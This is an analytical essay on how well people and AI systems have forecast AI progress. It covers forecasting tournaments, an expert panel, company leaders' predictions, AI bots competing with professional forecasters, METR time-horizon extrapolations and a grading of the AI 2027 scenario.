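Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the tournament gives no grounds for dismissing either side of the debate over AI risk as poor forecasters. The result doesn't show that all the long-run estimates are equally good, since none has been tested yet. It is also a weak test of whether skill matters, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The accuracy score is therefore a noisy measure of skill at forecasting AI, and such noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when a real link exists.

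Neither group held its long-run views very firmly. In a survey after the tournament, about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive by the end of 2072, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. Among experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The two-year difference between the dates can't explain gaps that large.

Older evidence from geopolitics suggests that expertise improves some long-range forecasts but not others. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage. Nobody knows yet whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or border changes in this respect.

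The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1, since both groups expected that answer.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

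The 2022 questions were asked when few people had used a language model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Institute's monthly panel, which began in June 2025. The panel started with about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute weights to match the US population. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the Institute plans to run the panel until 2028.

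In the first three rounds, the Institute found no significant difference between superforecasters and experts on 69% of the forecasts where it was clear whether a higher or lower number meant faster progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of these forecasts and more on 4%. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of forecasts. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same answers.

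A few of the panel's forecasts have already met results:

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | at least 33% |
| FrontierMath almost fully solved by the end of 2030 | expected by 23% of experts | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | about 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
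| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the programming score itself, and Todd, who is on the panel, supplies the other three results.

A forecast of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro amounts to two of the 15 problems, one more than the best systems had already solved. So even this clear miss depends on only a few problems.

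More than three-quarters of experts did not expect AI to master FrontierMath by 2030, but AI systems had nearly done so by September 2026. This result is harder to dismiss as a quirk of a small test, although Epoch AI has corrected many of the benchmark's problems since the panel answered.

The question about work shows most clearly how little change panelists expected. About 4.1% of American working hours already involved generative AI in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 meant no growth in a year when people were taking up AI quickly. The same experts expected the share to reach 18% by 2030, so they seem to have expected nearly all the growth to come after 2025.

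All four results exceeded the forecasts, but a full scoring of the panel may look more balanced. Questions that AI systems settle early get scored first, and many of the panel's slower questions remain open. In the fourth round, for example, the median expert expected the capacity of the largest data centres to reach 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040. The experts may have forecast too much change on some of the open questions.

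### How Todd ranked the forecasters

Todd's October 2026 comparison, which ranks AI experts above superforecasters and the public, also covers company leaders. He judges that the leaders' forecasts were only slightly too fast. If a leader said something would happen in six months, he writes, a good guess was six to 18 months.

Todd started with his own March 2025 article, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, rather than with a fixed list of questions. He then added surveys of researchers, some well-known public predictions and forecasts he had made for the panel. Critics of the article had accused him of believing company leaders' hype, so he had a reason to welcome the finding that most people had expected too little progress. He does grade himself harshly, though, counting about three of the article's informal numbers as on track and three or four as too slow.

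A larger problem is that Todd graded the forecasts in October, though several were for the end of 2026. He could already show that a forecast was too low if the result had passed it, but he couldn't yet show that one was too high. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic was already too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies still had until December to come true, and he lists it as within his interval. If it covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to more than double between July and December to reach it, a growth rate of about sevenfold a year.

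Waiting until January would probably not reverse Todd's main conclusion, because the benchmark forecasts missed by too much. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The record score passed 32% a year early and came close to 97% four years early. The order of the middle groups is less certain. Todd places experts clearly ahead of superforecasters, but the two groups can't be told apart on most panel questions.

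A forecaster can also overestimate progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that overall AI progress has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario described the single path its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Grading it as a median forecast would make them look more overconfident than they were.

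Mathematics provides the best support for forecasters who predicted fast progress. In the researcher survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The panel's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting this sort of progress in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" at the time.

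### Company leaders' own predictions

Todd's "only a little" sits oddly beside a list of what company leaders have predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would write 90% of code.
- Elon Musk of xAI said that AI would be smarter than any single human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents would join the workforce.

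All three of the company leaders' misses predicted faster progress than occurred. But the site collects what it calls the "loudest public predictions", so it leaves out cautious remarks that came true. By August 2026 it had settled only five of its 12 forecasts. The other two settled forecasts were a correct one about the Olympiad gold medal and an old, incorrect one about radiologists that didn't come from a company leader.

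Calling a prediction "missed" also doesn't show how late it is. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Amodei gave his forecast a range of three to six months. Under Todd's rule, the deadline moves to the second half of 2026, and whether AI met it depends on whose code you count. AI may already write nearly all the code at one company, but it writes far less at a bank. People may never agree on a date for Musk's prediction, because they will keep disagreeing about what makes a machine smarter than a person. Altman's has a similar weakness, since a company that uses one agent for one task could say that the agent has joined its workforce.

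These cases suggest a bias in any estimate of how late the leaders' predictions are. We can measure the delay only for predictions that have come true, and leaving out those still outstanding, which have the longest delays, makes the leaders look more accurate. An evaluator should start with every dated prediction a leader made in some period, and count each unmet one as late by at least the time since its deadline.

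Anthropic's forecast is the most demanding test of company leaders' predictions, because it will soon be due and describes the capability in enough detail to be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood's writer is sceptical of this forecast.

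If we applied Todd's ratio to this forecast, which he doesn't propose, AI of this kind could arrive any time between early 2027 and early 2031 and still fit the rule. That four-year range would be little help to someone who has to plan. Todd's rule is useful for claims about the next few months, where a threefold delay means a wait of a year.

Working in the industry doesn't seem enough to explain why company leaders forecast faster progress. Industry experts on the Institute's panel forecast much the same progress as academics and policy specialists, even though 20 of the 76 worked for one of five leading AI companies when the panel began. The leaders may know more than their employees, or have more reason to sound confident when they are raising money and hiring. They may also attract attention only when they make bold predictions. Their revenue projections don't show general optimism,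 since Anthropic's for 2025 were too low.

People outside the largest companies have also been too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered a large bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem that year. Both were wrong, though McLau had left a 40% chance that none would, and OpenAI announced a solution to one about nine months after his deadline. Marcus was too pessimistic about mathematics, but he correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four of a set of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2025.

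### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete with all of these people. Metaculus has run tournaments since 2024 in which a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, answers the same questions as a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals for each season. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

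| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). This p-value implies a standard error of about three points. A tie is the best single estimate, but the data are also consistent with a moderate lead, of up to about six points, for either the professionals or the bots.

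It also applies only to the best bots, since Wilson compares ten professionals with the top ten bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so pooling every available AI forecast would have worked poorly. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best systems did roughly as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. He now thinks the systems forecast nearly as well as skilled humans, which he denied a year earlier.

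He was not the only one to be surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. By summer 2026, the results of its own tournament no longer showed a clear difference between them. This doesn't show that AI has passed the professionals, but Cowen's forecast looks much better than Silver's, and Metaculus's projection may have been too slow.

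Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which points out that superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard. Their advantage was larger on questions taken from prediction markets, where they scored 0.40 and the nearest AI system scored 0.59 (lower is better). ForecastBench also generates questions from regularly published figures, such as interest rates and share prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's questions run from a week to ten years. Those resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data, which suits a system that can search and calculate quickly.

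Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the mix of questions is sound. An average can hide a large difference on one type of question, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Good Judgment also objects that the test leaves out teamwork and better ways of combining forecasts, which would help the humans. But the test already favours the humans in one way, because it compares a single AI system with the median of many superforecasters, as a reader of the Institute's post objected. In the 2022 tournament, taking a median improved forecasts by about one standard deviation, so a single superforecaster might do worse than the published comparison suggests.

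AI systems also have trouble with conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the chance of some event. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought newer systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Governments and companies often need conditional forecasts to predict the effects of their own decisions.

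Parity on general questions is weak evidence of how well AI systems forecast AI progress. FutureEval, the Metaculus project that includes these tournaments, has questions about AI, but its score against professionals combines all subjects. The 2022 participants' results show that groups can tie across many subjects and still differ in accuracy on AI.

The reasons to expect such a gap are conjecture. *Tetlock Among the Machines* lists as a strength of AI forecasters their ability to ground almost every part of a forecast in past frequencies. In forecasts of AI progress, that method failed when people used frequencies from a slower period. A language model may also have learned most of what it knows about AI from text written before the latest systems, so unless it looks up current results, it could start from an old score, as some people in the AI Digest survey did. On the other hand, a system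 that can check dozens of past benchmarks in half an hour could do the base-rate analysis that most human forecasters skipped in 2021. Anyone who wants to use a language model to forecast AI progress should ask for its record on AI questions alone and compare it with the score from simply extending the past trend.

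## Correcting the next forecast without overcorrecting

A forecaster who has been too low several times may raise all her numbers and then be wrong in a new way. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that in earlier years she felt she had expected too little of benchmark scores and too much of AI's usefulness. For 2025 she did the reverse, with forecasts somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. It is safer to find the part of the forecast that failed and change only that. This procedure takes the parts in order:

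1. Refresh the baseline. Look up the current record, its date and who measured it.
2. List two or three rival trends, including no change, and work out what each implies for the closing date.
3. Give each trend a weight, and write the weights down.
4. Set the width of the interval from the size of past errors, by running the same rules from earlier dates.
5. Check the limits of the quantity and the wording of the question.
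6. Write down what would change the forecast, and in which direction.

### METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026

The time-horizon question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its panel suits this procedure. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. If horizons double at a steady rate, the forecast is:

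horizon at the end = horizon now × 2^(months left / doubling time)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth may have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary on METR's updated figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4 and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

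With 8.4 months left on 20 April, or 7.8 months on 8 May, these rates lead to very different answers:

| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours on 20 April | From 3.1 hours on 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| No new record | 1.5 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| 3.5 months | 7.9 hours | 14.5 hours |

The median expert's answer matches the seven-month trend exactly, but that doesn't prove anyone used that trend. Someone who chose the midpoint, counted in doublings, between no change and the 3.5-month trend would also get 3.4 hours. Todd says he often set his early panel forecasts halfway between the faster trend and a return to the slower one. Only the panelists' written explanations could show which method they used.

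The starting date is uncertain too. METR published the 1.5-hour figure before the survey opened, and the model was older still. If its developer released it in mid-February, the seven-month trend gives 4.2 hours for a model released at the end of December, so the panel's median would be below even the older trend. But METR also needs time to test models released in December. If the delay is the same for both models, the delays cancel and 20 April is the right date to count from.

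On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Counting from 20 April, the four-month doubling trend would have reached that level in late August and the seven-month trend at the end of November. Panelists who answered before 8 May couldn't have used this figure, but later forecasters should start from it. They should copy it from METR, because secondhand figures differ. Naam, for example, gives 4 hours for the same model.

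A forecaster starting from the new record of 3.1 hours might consider three outcomes. The record may stay there if METR publishes nothing higher. It may reach about 6.5 hours, either because growth returns to doubling every seven months or because Mythos Preview was ahead of a four-month doubling trend that began at 1.5 hours and still holds. Or it may reach 12 hours if it keeps doubling every four months from 3.1 hours.

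Another measure gives some support to the four-month rate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The index rises by about 15 points a year, which implies three doublings a year, or one every four months. Both measures track much the same models, so this is not an independent check.

The fast rate also may not last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may have come from systems moving through the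 easier range below 30 minutes.

**The weights.** Suppose the forecaster gives 30% to no higher figure, 45% to 6.5 hours and 25% to 12 hours. These weights are judgements, and writing them down lets her see later which one was wrong. As with revenue, she should work in logarithms, and the weighted average is:

3.1^0.30 × 6.5^0.45 × 12^0.25 = 6.1 hours

To set the width of her forecast range, she can now test the two rates on earlier models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so errors on one are a fair guide to errors on the other.

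| Forecast | 7-month rate | 4-month rate | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, starting from o1 | 1.5 hours | 2.7 hours | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting from GPT-5 | 5.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 12 hours |

The seven-month rate was too low by a factor of about two both times. The four-month rate was closer, but forecasters settled on it partly by looking at these same models, so the comparison overstates its accuracy. Measurement adds more error. Lee reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". Her 80% interval therefore extends a little more than a factor of two above her central forecast of 6.1 hours, to about 14. Its lower end is the record, 3.1 hours, because she gave more than a 10% chance that there would be no higher figure. Todd's panel forecast had nearly the same centre, at 6 hours,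 but a much narrower range of about 5 to 9.

The current record is a lower bound for the forecast unless METR revises it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a March 2026 correction of a mistake that had affected its measurements. The forecast has no fixed upper bound, but when METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 80% success would have a 50% horizon well above 16 hours, and METR might decline to publish either figure.

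METR also warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The page had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The panel's question was about the longest horizon "achieved", so the forecaster should find out whether an unpublished horizon counts.

In May she might have written down what would change her forecast. If a figure above 6 hours were published by September, she would raise the weight on 12 hours. If no new figure were published by then, she would raise the weight on 3.1 hours. If there were a new set of tasks, she would start again.

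### What later readings do to the forecast

On 2 September, METR's list of updates still ended with Mythos Preview. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were for 50% success, so they don't bear on the record at 80%. If new records at 80% success arrive at random at a constant rate, a 30% chance of none in 7.8 months implies a 54% chance of none in the four months that remained. Because that chance is above half, the forecaster's median should have dropped from 6.1 hours to the existing record of 3.1.

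The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours may thus turn out almost exactly right because METR published little, even if AI systems kept improving. In that case, an evaluator would be wrong to credit the panelists with foreseeing slow progress.

By November, indirect estimates of what the systems can do were much higher than 3.1 hours. Naam calculates the 80% horizons that capability-index scores imply. From his figures, they are about 9 hours for OpenAI's systems and 6 hours for Google's. He says these are 33 and 41 times as long as the tasks the systems complete 80% of the time in the companies' own research, which he puts at about 16 and 9 minutes. The gap between the implied horizons and these real tasks matters to an employer, but the panel's question was about METR's tasks.

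In October, Todd still thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. METR published new evaluations of public models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that matter for AI research as both improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. A forecast made in December should take its baseline from those results.

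### How far to move after a few misses

Misses should change the weights on the competing trends, but by less than a simple count suggests. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the seven-month and four-month rates. Three results then come in above her forecasts, and each is three times as likely if the four-month rate is right. If the results are independent, the odds favoring the four-month rate rise to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. If one new training method produced all three, they count as one result and the odds are 3 to 1. If they have a correlation of 0.7, they count as about 1.25 results.

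| How she counts the three results | Weight on the 4-month rate | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 9.0 hours | 235 hours |
| As one result | 75% | 10.4 hours | 425 hours |
| As 1.25 results | 80% | 10.7 hours | 475 hours |
| As three results | 96% | 11.8 hours | 705 hours |

These forecasts start from 3.1 hours on 8 May and ignore the chance that METR publishes nothing. The choice among the four answers hardly matters for the end of 2026, since any reasonable interval would easily contain them all. By the end of 2028, the highest is three times the lowest. The forecaster who treats the results as independent also gives the slower rate only a 4% chance, so a year of slow progress would surprise her badly.

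A later miss counts as new evidence mainly when the forecaster had already revised her forecast after the earlier one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above the writer's expectations, but he revised his forecast only a little, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He revised it further when Opus 4.6 beat the expectations he had formed after those two. By contrast, if five more models pass 3.4 hours, together they will count as only one failure of the panel's May forecast.

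The same caution applies to news that supports a change a forecaster was already making. In late 2026 METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic. The main finding, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version of the report. Many forecasters then moved their dates for transformative AI earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction but worries that some moved their dates too far. He also asks what people had expected such a report to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the public.

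His question is most useful if forecasters answer it before the report appears. A forecaster who had written down "about 1.5 times" would have been modestly surprised, while one who had written "no change" would have been very surprised. Neither should treat the doubled speed as exact. If time horizons had been doubling every four months and now follow the faster pace, they would grow in a year by a factor of 15 at the bottom of METR's range, 64 at its central estimate and more than 500 at the top.

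### The opposite error: AI 2027

Anyone who reacted to the benchmark misses by adopting the scenario in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, would have overshot on many measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

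A pace of 1 means the world has kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it has moved half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion at publication and $500 billion as of October, about six months later. Two months divided by six gives a pace of about a third.

The project grades 15 predictions this way and combines the results. Averaging within categories first gives an overall pace of 58% to 66%, depending on whether the project uses means or medians. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers prefer the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central.

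A single ratio also depends heavily on how far ahead the prediction was. A four-month delay gives a two-month prediction a pace of 33%, but a two-year prediction a pace of 86%. Grading a scenario within its first year therefore makes small delays look large.

Flaws in a benchmark also affect the ratio. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of what was predicted. The audit that OpenAI published later suggests that a system could hardly have reached 85% legitimately, so flaws in the benchmark probably explain part of the shortfall.

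The lowest score in the grading, 17%, is for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, written from the graders' side, most of this shortfall comes from a revised estimate of the starting level. For example, the forecasters might have thought in April 2025 that AI already made this work 1.3 times as fast, and predicted 1.5 times a year later. If they then decide the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3, the speed-up has grown by as much as they predicted. But measured from their original starting figure of 1.3, it hasn't grown at all, so the pace is zero.

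The score for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is graded. METR's 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the chart the project first shared, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 model. In that run, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from 3.1 hours on 8 May, the horizon would have to double every month and a half. The forecast was on pace in 2025 because an accelerating curve looks much like steady doubling at first. METR found that steady doubling fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve did.

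The project adjusts its dates using the 65% pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication. At that pace, those 21 months become 32 (21 / 0.65), so the start moves to December 2027 and the end moves to the middle of 2029. The start would be May 2027 at a pace of 84% and April 2028 at 58%, so the averaging method alone moves it by 11 months. The project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and after allowing for that it puts the whole process between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

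Later in 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%, the range Todd cites. Kokotajlo used about 75%. The rise doesn't show that AI sped up by that amount, because they had dropped some old predictions about computing power and the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where the result was poor.

The pace may not stay constant either. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and describes this as several months ahead of that schedule.

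The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR measured how fast a capability index was rising from all causes and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. But the measure that looked furthest behind at the start of the year may have caught up by the end, and someone who had lengthened every timeline by the same 65% would have missed the catch-up.

### Why a long-run date can move the other way

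Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Benchmark scores rose fast over roughly the same period, especially on FrontierMath. Several explanations that don't involve a forecasting error could account for this apparent contradiction.

The question's criteria are strict and have little to do with recent benchmarks. A single system must pass a demanding Turing test, score at least 90% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web. If each of the four conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met and confirmed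 by some date, the chance of all four would be 41%. Companies have little reason to run these tests, so the date partly depends on whether anyone runs them.

The passing of time explains much of the shift too. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If the monthly chance of success were constant, as it was for the breakthrough in the discussion of Platt's law, the median would still be 20 months away in July 2026, which would put it in March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months of the shift, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. The people answering may also have changed, since anyone can join or leave.

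Steady progress can be a reason to move a forecast later if the earlier date depended on a sudden jump. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers its estimated chance of full automation by 2033 for this reason. It accepts that 2025 strengthened the case for extending METR's trend, but gives more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, then moved some of them earlier again because of faster models in early 2026.

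A forecaster may also think that benchmark scores are weak evidence of general ability. Epoch AI notes that people can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, and calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. A high FrontierMath score gives such a forecaster reason to correct their next FrontierMath forecast, but little reason to correct other forecasts.

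These reasons may not explain the whole shift, and some users may have failed to connect the two kinds of forecast. Metaculus could find out by asking the same people for a separate date for each of the four conditions. If only the date for the Atari game had moved, we would learn almost nothing about language models from the shift.

Even where the link is clear, a single surprise should move a long-run date only a little. Mythos Preview reached a horizon of 3.1 hours about three and a half months earlier than the four-month doubling trend predicted. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, every later milestone will also arrive about three and a half months early. A change in the doubling time matters far more. Growing from 3.1 hours to one working month, or about 167 hours, takes 5.8 doublings, which is 23 months if each doubling takes four months and 40 months if each takes seven.

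Changing the capability threshold in a forecast can move the predicted date as much as a surprising result does. In early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thinks an AI needs to replace human programmers from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that judgement alone brings his date forward by more than six months, and no benchmark score can show whether the new threshold is right.
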